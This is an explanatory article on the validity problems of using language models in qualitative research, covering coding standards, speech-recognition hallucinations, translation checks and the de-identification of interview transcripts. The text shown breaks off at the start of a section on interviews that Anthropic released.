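# Using language models in qualitative social research: threats to validity, checks and disclosure

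## Qualitative analysis and the standards by which it is judged

Qualitative research is the part of social science that studies words, images and observed behaviour rather than counts. Its most common material is interviews, but researchers also use group discussions, field notes, diaries, official documents and open-ended survey answers. They want to learn how people understand their own situation and why they act as they do. Much of the work is analysis, in which researchers read hundreds of pages closely, often several times, and work out what claims the material supports. In recent years, social scientists have begun to use language models for parts of this work. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a written instruction (a prompt). Judging how well a model does the work requires a standard for good analysis, and qualitative researchers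 disagreed about that standard long before they began using models.

### From interview to finding

A survey can show that fewer nurses resign after a hospital changes its work schedule, but it is much worse at showing what the schedule means to them or why the same change might fail in another town. In the interview *A Realist Approach, Research Design and Engagement in Supporting Researchers* (Maxwell and Kiegelmann, 2023), the methodologist Joseph Maxwell counts meaning and context among the main strengths of qualitative work. He argues that people's beliefs are part of what causes their behaviour, and that the setting affects what effect any cause has.

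Researchers usually get from an interview to a finding by producing a transcript, a set of codes, a smaller set of themes and a written argument. A code is a short label that the researcher attaches to a passage to record what it is about or what it does. *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) uses as its running example Eileen Joy's doctoral project on child protection in Aotearoa New Zealand, which drew on five policy documents and interviews with 24 social workers. Where the material openly described Māori people as difficult for services to reach, Joy attached the code "Māori as hard to reach". This is a semantic code, which stays with the surface meaning. Where she saw Māori words and concepts put in as tokens, she wrote "brown-washing", which is a latent code, a label for something implicit that the researcher infers.

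Some researchers write a codebook, which lists codes with their definitions, rules for applying them, and examples. In deductive coding, researchers fix the codes before reading the text, while in inductive coding they develop them as they read. Braun and Clarke (2020) point out in *One size fits all?* that nobody reads without theoretical assumptions, and they treat the two approaches as ends of a continuum. They also use "deductive" more broadly, to mean reading data through an existing theory, such as attachment theory, with or without a list of codes.

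A theme is a pattern of meaning that the analyst argues runs through many passages, so it is a claim that other people can dispute. Researchers also use the word more loosely, for a heading such as "barriers to care" with everything that anyone said about barriers collected under it. Joy and colleagues call this a topic summary, and keep "theme" for a meaning that many passages share and that one central idea holds together.

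Researchers seldom work through the stages once, in order. Joy first coded in NVivo, a program for managing qualitative data, in finer and finer detail until the number of codes overwhelmed her. She then grouped them quickly, and the software's hierarchy made the groups hard to change. After a break, she recoded by hand. By then she had switched to a different body of theory, so some of the old codes were no longer relevant to her question. She was reading the same material with different questions in mind, more than correcting mistakes in the first round.

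### One passage, two codings

In an invented example of this difficulty, a researcher studying staffing in remote health services interviews the only dialysis nurse on an island. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and most patients need it several times a week. When the researcher brings up the new rota, or work schedule, the nurse says, "The new rota is wonderful. I see my kids on Sundays now. Well, some Sundays."

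A coder could label this "satisfaction with the rota" and defend the label from the nurse's words. She calls the rota wonderful and gives a concrete benefit, time with her children. Her "now" implies that things were worse before. On this reading, she corrects herself with "Well, some Sundays" because she does not want to overstate a real improvement.

Another coder could label the same three sentences "ironic complaint". The nurse first speaks of Sundays, then of only some Sundays, and "wonderful" is a strong word for that. Nobody else on the island does her job, so a free Sunday on the rota is free only if no patient needs her. On this reading, her praise is a complaint about a benefit that her employer has announced but only half delivered.

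The transcript alone does not show which coding is right. The recording might, if she laughs or her voice goes flat on "wonderful". Something she says twenty minutes later about her last holiday might also help, as might learning that she had every second Sunday off under the old rota, if the researcher thinks to ask. The choice matters because, if answers like hers recur across the interviews, one coding leads to the finding that staff welcomed the new rota, and the other to the finding that they have learned to praise a reform that has barely reached them.

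### Three families of thematic analysis

Thematic analysis is the general name for methods that look for themes across qualitative data. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two psychologists who published an influential guide to it in 2006, now sort its versions into three families: coding reliability, codebook and reflexive. The reflexive approach is their own. The comparison below follows Joy and colleagues.

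| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theme is | typically a topic summary | often a topic summary, sometimes a shared meaning | a shared meaning with a central idea |
| Coding | applies a fixed codebook | follows a structured codebook | stays open and changes as the analysis develops |
| Themes take shape | early | mostly early | gradually, and become final only at the end |
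| The researcher's standpoint is | a threat to validity, which multiple coders control | something to acknowledge, while the codebook provides consistency | an essential resource |

If two coders in a coding reliability study separately label the nurse's answer, one as "satisfaction" and the other as "ironic complaint", at least one of them has made an error, which the procedure is designed to catch. The team measures how often its coders agree, commonly with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and settles disputed passages by consensus. It might also add a codebook rule that praise is taken at face value unless the speaker withdraws it, though it would then need another rule to decide whether "Well, some Sundays" counts as withdrawing it. These steps make the coding consistent, but they cannot show that the agreed code is right. Two coders who have learned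 to take "wonderful" at face value will agree with each other, and both will be wrong if the nurse was being ironic.

Codebook approaches include framework analysis, template analysis and matrix analysis. Researchers who use them also work from a structured list, but according to Braun and Clarke they do not usually treat agreement between coders as a measure of quality, and in some versions they refine or add themes as they go. The nurse's answer might sit under "effects of the rota on family life", which fits both readings. The error to avoid with these approaches is using a codebook that has no room for what she said. A team with only "positive view" and "negative view" on its list would do better to change the list than to force a choice.

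In reflexive work, the mismatch between the two coders need not be an error. A single researcher can do the whole analysis, there is no codebook to depart from, and Joy and colleagues advise coding a passage twice if it holds two relevant ideas. Braun and Clarke open their article with a comment from an anonymous reviewer who asked them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias. They think the request rests on a misunderstanding. If meaning depends on context and the researcher's perspective helps to produce the knowledge, they argue, then demonstrating coding reliability is "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

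A reflexive analyst can still go wrong. Braun and Clarke list ten common problems in published work, the first of which is treating thematic analysis as one method and citing incompatible versions of it together. An analyst can also present a topic summary as a theme, settle on an answer too early, or keep a theme that does not fit the data on a second reading. A tired analyst who codes the nurse as satisfied because the word "wonderful" appears has done poor work, and the agreement of a second tired coder would not improve it.

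Most of the obvious tests of a language model compare its codes with those of human coders. The value of a high rate of agreement depends on the type of study. In a coding reliability study, it is the kind of evidence researchers already accept. It is of some use in a codebook study and almost irrelevant in a reflexive one.

### Two sets of standards

The dispute over agreement reflects two vocabularies for research quality, one of which comes from measurement. A measure is valid if it captures what the researcher intends, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. The two coders who both take an ironic "wonderful" at face value produce codes that are reliable but not valid. Methodologists divide validity into internal validity (the finding is true of the cases studied) and external validity (it holds elsewhere), and they add objectivity, meaning freedom from the investigator's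 bias.

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, American specialists in educational research and evaluation, built the other vocabulary in the 1980s, after critics had demanded proof that qualitative studies were rigorous. In *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, Lincoln and Guba (1988) explain that they rejected the conventional criteria as incompatible with the assumptions of their kind of research, which holds that people construct multiple realities and that no investigator stands outside them. They proposed four parallel terms that together make up "trustworthiness": credibility (for internal validity), transferability (for external validity), dependability (for reliability) and confirmability (for objectivity).

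Guba and Lincoln (2001) give the most compact account of how a researcher establishes each of these, in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*. Credibility comes from long engagement at the site, persistent observation, discussion with an outside critic, a search for cases that contradict the emerging account, and continual comparison of the researcher's current views with their initial expectations. They rate member checks above all of these. In a member check, the researcher takes data and interpretations back to the people concerned to test them. In the island study, the researcher would show the nurse the words "ironic complaint" and ask what she makes of them.

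Readers, rather than the researcher, judge whether a finding is transferable. They decide whether their own setting is similar enough to the one in the report for the finding to be worth trying there, and the researcher must describe the setting in enough detail for them to do so. For example, a reader who runs a clinic with a staff of forty needs to know that the nurse in the study works alone.

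An outside auditor assesses both dependability and confirmability, a job Guba and Lincoln compare to auditing a company's accounts. For dependability, the auditor examines the record of the inquiry to see what the researcher decided and why. For confirmability, the auditor traces the claims back to their sources through the steps that turned the raw material into the finished account. If the report concludes that staff were quietly unhappy with the rota, the auditor should be able to trace that conclusion to the nurse's three sentences and see who labelled them, when and on what grounds. Neither assessment requires a second coder to assign the same label.

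Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online methods textbook, reports that many quantitative researchers see the new terms as a relabelling of the old ones, meant to win qualitative research more legitimacy, and think the original criteria apply perfectly well to qualitative data. Guba and Lincoln themselves accept that their four criteria are not fully adequate for the research they have in mind, because they parallel the conventional ones, and they add a further set of "authenticity" criteria. One of these is fairness, which depends on whether the report considers all the competing accounts, so a fair report on the rota would include the account of the manager who drew it up.

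### Interpretive validity and reflexivity

Maxwell kept the word validity, and told Kiegelmann that it comes down to how a researcher answers the question "Why should we believe it?" The answer has to be evidence that rules out other explanations. In 1992 he divided validity into types, which Ronkainen and Wiltshire (2021) recommend to their own field in *Rethinking validity in qualitative sport and exercise psychology research*. Descriptive validity is factual accuracy, such as whether the nurse said "Well, some Sundays" and whether the transcriber kept the "Well". Interpretive validity is the degree to which an account captures what participants meant, in their context, and to which the researcher can defend it from the data. Theoretical validity concerns the explanation, for instance that people who work alone for the only employer around will phrase their complaints as praise. The types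 build on each other, so if the transcriber drops those three words as filler, the researcher has no irony to interpret and nothing for the theory to explain.

Interpretive validity requires the researcher to report each person's perception as that person holds it, but not to decide who is right. Ronkainen and Wiltshire give the example of an athlete who feels bullied by a coach, while the coach believes that strict discipline builds character. Both perceptions are real, and a valid account reports both.

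Researchers always have to infer such perceptions, and Maxwell is more cautious about this than the advocates of member checks. Participants may not know their own feelings, may misremember them, or may hide them. The nurse could tell the researcher that she meant every word about the rota, but she might say so because the island is so small that her manager will recognise her in the report. Her answer is strong evidence but not conclusive. Sparkes, a relativist critic, made a related complaint in 1998 that nothing guarantees that participants know the truth about the matter either.

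Relativists and realists disagree about how firmly anyone can reject a reading. Relativists such as Sparkes and Smith hold that there are many realities, each dependent on a mind. They deny that "anything goes", and they rely on debate and on practical and moral judgement to sort good interpretations from bad. Ronkainen and Wiltshire reply that this gives no guidance on whose judgement should prevail when people differ. In their view, a claim about the nurse must be judged against something outside the researcher's mind, even if nobody can ever inspect it directly. The two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy. Neither would accept "indifferent to family life" as a code for the nurse's answer, since nothing in it suggests that. They disagree about the two defensible readings, because a realist thinks the nurse meant something in particular, whether or not the researcher can find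 out what, while a relativist can accept both.

Two careful people can read the same three sentences very differently, so it matters who is reading. Reflexivity is the researcher's examination of how their own position shapes what they see in the data. *A practical guide to reflexivity in qualitative research*, written for medical educators, defines it as a set of continuous and collaborative practices, so it can't be left to a paragraph added at the end. Someone who has worked hospital weekends will probably notice the complaint in "some Sundays" at once, while someone who has spent a year designing rotas may read thanks. Neither can set their background aside, but both can write it down, ask what it makes them quick or slow to notice, and reread the passage.

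Reflexivity takes up a fair amount of a study's time in practice. Joy had gone from enthusiast to critic of the prevention science she was studying, and she used a journal and supervision to question how that history was shaping her reading. In *Invisible Agency in the Search for Healing*, a study of patients with hard-to-heal wounds, the lead researcher came from the same primary care setting as the people interviewed. This familiarity made the routines easier to understand, but it also created a risk of assuming shared meanings or overlooking whatever seemed ordinary. The researcher wrote reflexive notes after every interview, and the team checked its interpretations against what participants had said. Lincoln and Guba had asked for some of this reflection to be included in the report, in a section where the investigators discuss their own experience of the fieldwork.

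### What a language model does with the passage

A language model receives the nurse's three sentences as tokens, chunks of text that average about four characters in English, together with the prompt and any other text the researcher supplies. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply might be "satisfaction with the rota" or "ironic complaint", depending on the model's training, the wording of the prompt, how much of the interview fits into the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) and, in part, chance. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that a setting called temperature controls how far the selection strays from the most probable token, and that even at zero many commercial services do not guarantee the same output twice.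 They find that researchers use models at almost every step of a study: searching the literature, drafting interview guides, practising on simulated participants, cleaning and translating transcripts, grouping passages by topic, suggesting codes, applying codes from a codebook, and developing and writing up themes. They add that a model does not hold a position as a researcher does, although its training text may favour some people's norms and experiences over others'.

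## Transcribing and translating interviews

Researchers have to transcribe an interview before they can code it, and translate it if they work in another language. The work is slow. *Saudi mothers' experiences of caregiving within the care economy* describes a month spent transcribing Arabic recordings by hand, which the researcher valued because it taught her the material. Many researchers now use software for both tasks. Coders who see only the final text cannot recover what was lost in transcription or translation.

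### From recording to transcript

A transcript keeps the words but loses most of the other things a listener hears. *Experience of illness with chronic singultus*, an interview study of people with persistent hiccups, warns that intonation, facial expression and gesture can disappear at transcription, and that implications obvious to native speakers can disappear at translation. Human typists lose these things too, but they can follow an instruction to mark a laugh or a long pause. Automatic speech recognisers mostly produce plain words, and they tidy them. Whisper, the best known of these programs, was released by OpenAI in 2022. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, it wrote "going to" and "kind of" where human transcribers had typed "gonna" and "kinda". This does no harm if the researcher wants to know what people talked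 about, but it removes the evidence needed to study how they change their speech in front of an official.

Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. CNTI (2025), a research centre on news and technology, found in a review that transcription tools remain most accurate for a narrow range of standard American English accents and dialects. Switching languages within a sentence also causes problems for programs built to handle one language at a time.

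The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* compared automatic and manual transcripts of 342 German psychotherapy sessions and found a mean rate of about 27 per cent for a 2023 version of Whisper. This figure may overstate the problem because the study averaged the rate over sentences, so a one-word reply typed as "yep" instead of "yup" counts as completely wrong.

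A low error rate can be just as misleading. The island nurse said of her rota, "The new rota is wonderful. I see my kids on Sundays now. Well, some Sundays." A transcript that omits "Well" from these fifteen words has an error rate of just under 7 per cent, as does one that changes "kids" to "children", but only the omission removes the signal that she is taking something back.

### Words that nobody spoke

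Speech recognisers can also add sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from 437 American English speakers, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers selected segments where two runs gave different text and Whisper's version was longer than the human transcript, then read them to check for invented text. They found it in 1.4 per cent of transcriptions. The segments averaged ten seconds, so at that rate about five segments in an hour of interview would contain invented text. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

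Any reader would catch some of the inventions, such as a blood-soaked stroller in a story about a cat up a tree. Others were plausible. When one speaker, retelling the same story, said that the girl called her dad to bring the cat down, Whisper added "That's my daughter," which a coder would have no reason to doubt. A smaller test, *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), found invented sentences in four of sixteen conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and the transcript had her mourning a wife "whom I loved so much".

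The errors also fell more often on some participants than on others. Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent from the rest, and the gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, education and other traits. They suspect that pauses are the cause, because Whisper invented text more often in segments with more silence or background noise. The same problem could affect very old people or anyone interviewed in a second language. It is a particular problem for qualitative research because people also pause when a question is painful, and a coder would want to know about that pause.

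Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 faulty segments in December 2023, after an update, and only 12 still produced invented text. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through five rival companies' systems, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed segments where only a rival fails. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) later tested several newer recognisers on recordings of pure noise, and two Chinese systems, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for about a quarter of them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that some models are also trained on Whisper's transcripts, so they can inherit its faults.

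Estimates of how often Whisper produces text for audio without speech vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the large-v3 version did so for 40 per cent of clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87 per cent on a different set and cut it to 27 per cent by adjusting the model's internal activity. These are not error rates for interviews, which are mostly speech, but they are a reason to check transcripts against the recording at the silences. Engineering seems likely to remove most of this weakness.

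Transcription software also has to identify who is speaking. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Socioscope project, which has collected some 1,430 hours of interviews about food production in 31 countries. The project's team found speech credited to the wrong person when the interviewer and interviewee had similar voices. An interviewer's leading question can then be mistaken for the participant's opinion. The project never overwrites a recording. It also links each turn of speech to its source, and the team reports using those links more than it expected.

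### Translation is already interpretation

Better engineering may not remove the conflict in translation between literal accuracy and equivalence of meaning. A translation is literally accurate if each statement in the original has a correct counterpart. It is equivalent in meaning if a reader can draw the same conclusions from it that a competent listener would draw from the original, including conclusions about tone, politeness and what the speaker left unsaid. A translator often has to give up some literal accuracy to preserve meaning, and must understand the speaker to know when to do so.

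Temple and Young (2004), in *Qualitative research and translation dilemmas*, argue that researchers' views on whether it matters who translates follow from their views on knowledge, whether or not they notice. If researchers are neutral, translation is a technical task with a correct result, and it doesn't matter who does it. If people's place in the world shapes what they see, this applies to translators too, and "there is no neutral position from which to translate". The translator has to judge which meanings match, so she is also an analyst. Temple and Young complain that even reflexive researchers forget this and print quotations as if every interviewee had spoken fluent English.

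British Sign Language has no written form and carries grammar in facial expression and the use of space. A short signed utterance may need several English sentences, which present in sequence what the signer expressed all at once. Spoken languages pose milder difficulties, such as kinship terms or idioms with no English counterpart. In *Living in the shadows*, a study of Zimbabwean migrants in South Africa, the researcher kept Tshivenda expressions beside the English wherever they mattered to the analysis.

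Temple and Young favour making the translator's role visible. They describe researchers who interviewed their interpreters about their own views of the topic, or discussed word choices with them. A language model can usefully list alternative renderings on request, but researchers cannot question it about its experience of the community, because it has none. It relies instead on patterns in its training text. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, cites research in which models completing Arabic sentences about food or names too often supplied Western ones, and argues that matching meanings word for word does not guarantee a cultural match. His paper reports no new test of interview translation. Future models may well choose better words, but someone who knows the participants will still have to judge whether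 those words suit them.

### How a good back-translation can hide a bad translation

The standard check is back-translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, puts the translation back into the first language, and the researcher compares the two versions. The nurse's answer shows how this can fail. Suppose that she speaks English and the team codes in German. The recogniser drops "Well" as a filler, which leaves "I see my kids on Sundays now, some Sundays." That looks like a stumble, so the translation smooths it over:

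*Der neue Dienstplan ist wunderbar. Ich sehe meine Kinder jetzt an manchen Sonntagen.*

Translated back into English, this reads "The new rota is wonderful. I now see my children on some Sundays." The facts are unchanged, but the nurse first said she sees her children on Sundays and then limited this to some Sundays. The German version turns this into one modest, contented statement. This removes any reason for a coder to hesitate between "satisfaction" and "ironic complaint", as they might have done with the original.

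The researcher who compares the two English versions will probably approve the translation, since the versions seem to differ only in style. The word "wonderful" is even less useful as a check, because it comes back as "wonderful" whether or not a German reader would hear sarcasm in *wunderbar*. A skilled back-translator, human or machine, can also hide faults by turning stiff German into natural English, while the German text that the coders will use stays stiff. And if the comparison starts from the transcript instead of the recording, nobody will notice that the "Well" is missing.

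Larkin, Dierckx de Casterlé and Schotsmans (2007), in *Multilingual Translation Issues in Qualitative Research*, noted that critics faulted back-translation for weak conceptual equivalence, and that the literature on translation had concentrated on questionnaires and other measuring instruments. A questionnaire item is short and the people who wrote it can explain what they meant, but to confirm what an interviewee meant by an aside, the researcher has to go back and ask.

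A person who reads the translation can catch problems that back-translation can miss. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, used machine translation for its survey materials. An author fluent in French read the preliminary French version and found that it was losing the conversational tone, even though French has about as much training text as any language other than English.

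### What the tests cover

Very few published studies have tested how well language models translate interviews or open-ended answers. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026), a review of 75 studies, lists evidence from non-English settings among the gaps. Most of the evidence on translation comes from documents, questionnaires or test sentences, so researchers have to guess how far it applies to speech.

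*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages. Scores on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning were high throughout, with no significant difference between languages with much training text, such as Spanish, and those with little, such as Haitian Creole. But medical documents use careful standard prose, and the translation of a word like the nurse's "Well" would hardly affect a measure of overall similarity.

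Other tests find large gaps between languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), native speakers rated translations from English by four smaller or older models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Hausa translations scored between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, while those in Fongbe, a language of Benin, scored between 1.0 and 2.2. One common automatic measure barely distinguished good translations from bad in either language, so it would not have alerted a researcher to the bad ones. Models have improved quickly. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which tested translation of scientific text in six African languages, scored GPT-5.4 above GPT-4o for fluency in all six. In Luganda, GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 and GPT-4o scored 2.0.

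Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English, then had another model assess the errors. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, returned an acceptable text 97 per cent of the time on three chains of well-resourced languages. On the African and South American chains it did so 59 per cent of the time, and the next-best model 32 per cent. A single translation would do better than a chain of four, so the gap between the groups of languages matters more than the scores themselves. Averaged over all the models, informal language, which is common in interviews, was by far the hardest category, with 31 per cent of texts acceptable against 62 per cent for plain statements of fact and logic.

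The paper acknowledges that translating a text back into its original language can hide errors in formality and nuance. It tried 60 sentences designed to provoke such errors and concluded that current models largely withstand the problem, partly because the ranking of models hardly changed. This supports using round-trip translation to rank models more than it supports trusting any one translation, because a stable ranking does not show that the intermediate translation kept the original's tone.

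### Three ways to order the work

Most teams that share no common language translate first and code afterwards. The study *WHO guidelines on physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep* did so with Mongolian interviews, because one of its two coders did not know Mongolian. Microsoft's Copilot translated the interviews into English, and the bilingual first author checked all of the translation against the original. The team put meaning ahead of literal wording and refined some spoken expressions for clarity, which is sensible but can remove words such as "Well". In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of health workers in rural India, Gemini 3 Pro turned Hindi recordings into English text. An interviewer checked two interviews and two recorded calls. The team also compared every published quotation with the audio, but errors in unquoted passages could still have affected the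 coding.

When interviews are translated before they are analyzed, only someone who knows both languages and checks the original can detect a mistranslation. This also limits comparisons of human and machine analysis that start from translated interviews, such as the Ugandan study *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*. In *FAIR* (2025), a study of programming contests, bilingual team members reviewed GPT-4o's translations and coders could consult the original beside the English for key excerpts, which reduced the risk.

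A team can instead code in the original language and translate only what it will print. *Supporting Families During End-of-Life Care in Intensive Care Units*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, coded eleven interviews in Arabic and four in English. One bilingual researcher translated the chosen quotations, another translated them back, and the first author compared all three versions. With this approach, every coder can notice a misreading while coding, and a bad translation affects the quotation but not the analysis. However, colleagues and reviewers who don't know the language have to take the coding on trust, although printing the original beside the translation lets some readers check the quotations. The team also needs enough people who speak the language, and for many languages a shortage of speakers is why it wanted machine translation.

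The newest option is to have a model code the untranslated text. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tried this with German survey answers and describes such evaluations as scarce. Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers*, compared ChatGPT-4 with human analysts on Japanese clinical interviews. This method avoids a written translation, but the model may still translate as it works. Skorobogat and colleagues found that the models they examined nearly always reasoned in English, even when they answered in another language. That study used mathematics and knowledge questions, so the result may not hold for coding.

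This error is hardest to catch for a researcher who cannot read the original language, because she cannot check the model's English code against the passage. She can ask the model for a translation, but if it treated the nurse's "wonderful" as sincere when coding, it may well do so again when translating, and the two outputs will seem to confirm each other. Only a speaker of the language who codes some of the same passages without seeing the model's answers can find the error. That person also needs the recording to hear that the nurse said "wonderful" in a flat voice.

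## Removing identifying details from transcripts

Researchers usually promise participants confidentiality, so they de-identify a transcript before sharing it or publishing quotations from it, removing or replacing details that reveal who the participant is. Language models have become good at finding names, which is one part of this work, but they have also become good at working out who a person is after the names are removed.

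### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or patient number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier can single a person out when combined with other details. *U‑M Collaborators and Washington University Team Help Advance Safe Sharing*, an article from the Michigan data archive ICPSR, gives the example of a chief executive. Many people hold that job, but far fewer hold it in Missouri, and only one holds it at a particular company in St. Louis.

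Suppose a nurse says early in her interview, "I'm the only dialysis nurse on the island." The sentence contains no name, date or number, but everyone on the island would know who said it, and a stranger could probably find out from the clinic's website. The UK Data Service, the British national archive for social data, calls this "jigsaw identification". Its *Anonymisation for text data* includes a rare occupation in a small community among its examples.

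Identifying details are harder to remove from interviews than from most documents because people reveal who they are gradually. A participant may mention her job on page 2, her husband's employer on page 9 and her daughter's illness on page 20. Each detail may seem harmless to a researcher who reads one page at a time, but together they could identify her. *DialogPII* (2026), which presents a collection of invented conversations in 11 languages for testing de-identification software, warns that methods built for documents do not transfer easily to conversation.

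### Detecting, replacing and reviewing

The researcher or a program first marks every passage that might identify someone. The researcher then replaces each detail with a pseudonym or label, makes it more general, or cuts it and marks the cut. Finally, someone reads the whole edited transcript to check what an outsider could work out from it, and logs the changes.

Replacing identifying details can make a transcript hard to follow. In an example from the UK Data Service, a speaker from Norwich names three colleagues and says she is still good friends with one of them. Replacing every name with X produces "My best colleagues from day one were X, X and X", and the reader can no longer tell which colleague is the friend. The Service prefers labels such as "[colleague 2]" and "[city in Eastern England]", which hide the speaker's identity while keeping her account understandable.

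A program can help more with marking identifying details than with the final reading. De-ID, a commercial program that ICPSR helped to develop, colours details by risk and suggests replacements. Albert Lai, one of its developers, says that it can flag a person's age but can't determine whether age, profession and workplace together make someone unique.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a program marks identifying details. Recall is the share of the identifying details that it finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose a transcript contains 40 identifying details. One program marks 50 passages, of which 38 are identifying details and 12 are harmless. Its recall is 95 per cent (38 out of 40), and its precision is 76 per cent (38 out of 50). A second program marks 34 passages, all correctly. Its precision is 100 per cent, but its recall is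 85 per cent (34 out of 40).

The cautious program is worse for this purpose. A reviewer can restore 12 harmless passages in a few minutes, but a reviewer who checks only the marked passages will not see the six identifying details that the cautious program missed. Any one of those details may be enough to identify the participant. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, for example, a program called AnonCAT, adapted to one hospital's records, had a precision of 97.8 per cent but a recall of 85.0 per cent, so it missed about one identifying detail in seven.

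A program with high recall can still leave a participant identifiable, because every detail counts equally towards recall. If the two details the first program misses are "only dialysis nurse" and "island", its recall is still 95 per cent, but the nurse can be identified.

### How well models find names

Models that run on a researcher's own computer can now find nearly all standard identifiers. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested one such system on hospital nursing notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the real identifiers. The system combined Gemma 4, an open model that ran on a single graphics card, with fixed rules and a smaller model trained on clinical notes. It missed 10 of 889 identifiers, though nearly half of what it marked was not an identifier. When Burkin had Gemma check its own findings during development, it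 rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. A second pass by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, worked with transcripts of mathematics tutoring, where "Riemann" may be a pupil or part of the lesson. Small local programs proposed passages, and a local Gemma model decided which to remove. The team compared this system with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model that had to read each dialogue whole and list the identifiers. Gemini missed most identifiers on the platform with longer dialogues. The local system had an advantage because it had trained on data from the two platforms tested, and Gemini did much better on a separate set of dialogues chosen for their ambiguous names. But one of the local models also missed more in longer dialogues when it had to read them whole, so it is probably safer to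 give a model an hour-long interview in short pieces, as Burkin did with his notes.

*Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary social research. The researchers had 175 workplace interviews from two studies and measured detection of identifying details in ten transcripts from each study. Phi, the better of two small local models, found more identifiers than a human reviewer, particularly indirect ones, but it also made more false marks.

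| Test | Text | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Gemma 4, rules and clinical model | 98.9% | about 54% |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Gemma 4 and rules | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tutoring, two platforms | Local two-step system | 97.8%, 97.7% | 92.6%, 95.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tutoring, two platforms | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0%, 38.9% | 96.2%, 98.4% |
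| Adeseye and colleagues | Interviews, two studies | Phi | 91.3%, 93.5% | 96.6%, 95.1% |

The first four rows mostly concern names, dates, places and numbers. Adeseye and colleagues did include life details, but their figures come from only 20 transcripts.

### Life details are harder

Researchers have begun to test whether anonymised text still identifies people by having models try to recover their identities. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated texts such as medical appointments and meetings from real US census profiles and ran them through a range of anonymisation tools. A model then guessed each person's details from the remaining text. The team counted someone as re-identified if fewer than five Americans were likely to fit the correct guesses. When the text stated the details plainly, the tools cut the share of people re-identified from 100 per cent to 44 per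 cent on average. When the text only implied them, the share fell only from 32 per cent to 28 per cent. The tools included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better.

Models have also become better at identifying people from transcripts. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public information, so they knew the correct identity in each case. They took 143 interviews in which at least one model with web search could identify the person, and removed names and similar details with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. At least one model still identified the person in 85 per cent of them. Replacing the revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75 per cent to 34 per cent, but researchers can hardly publish interviews containing false facts.

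These people had all promoted themselves online, so the rates would be lower for most research participants. More worryingly, three models identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the full set from their training alone, without any web search. All three are open models that anyone with enough computing power can run, so no company can refuse a request to identify someone.

### The interviews that Anthropic released

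In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Its model Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each, in a first test of a method that Anthropic later used with about 81,000 people. According to Anthropic (2025), 1,000 participants came from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science, and all consented to the release.

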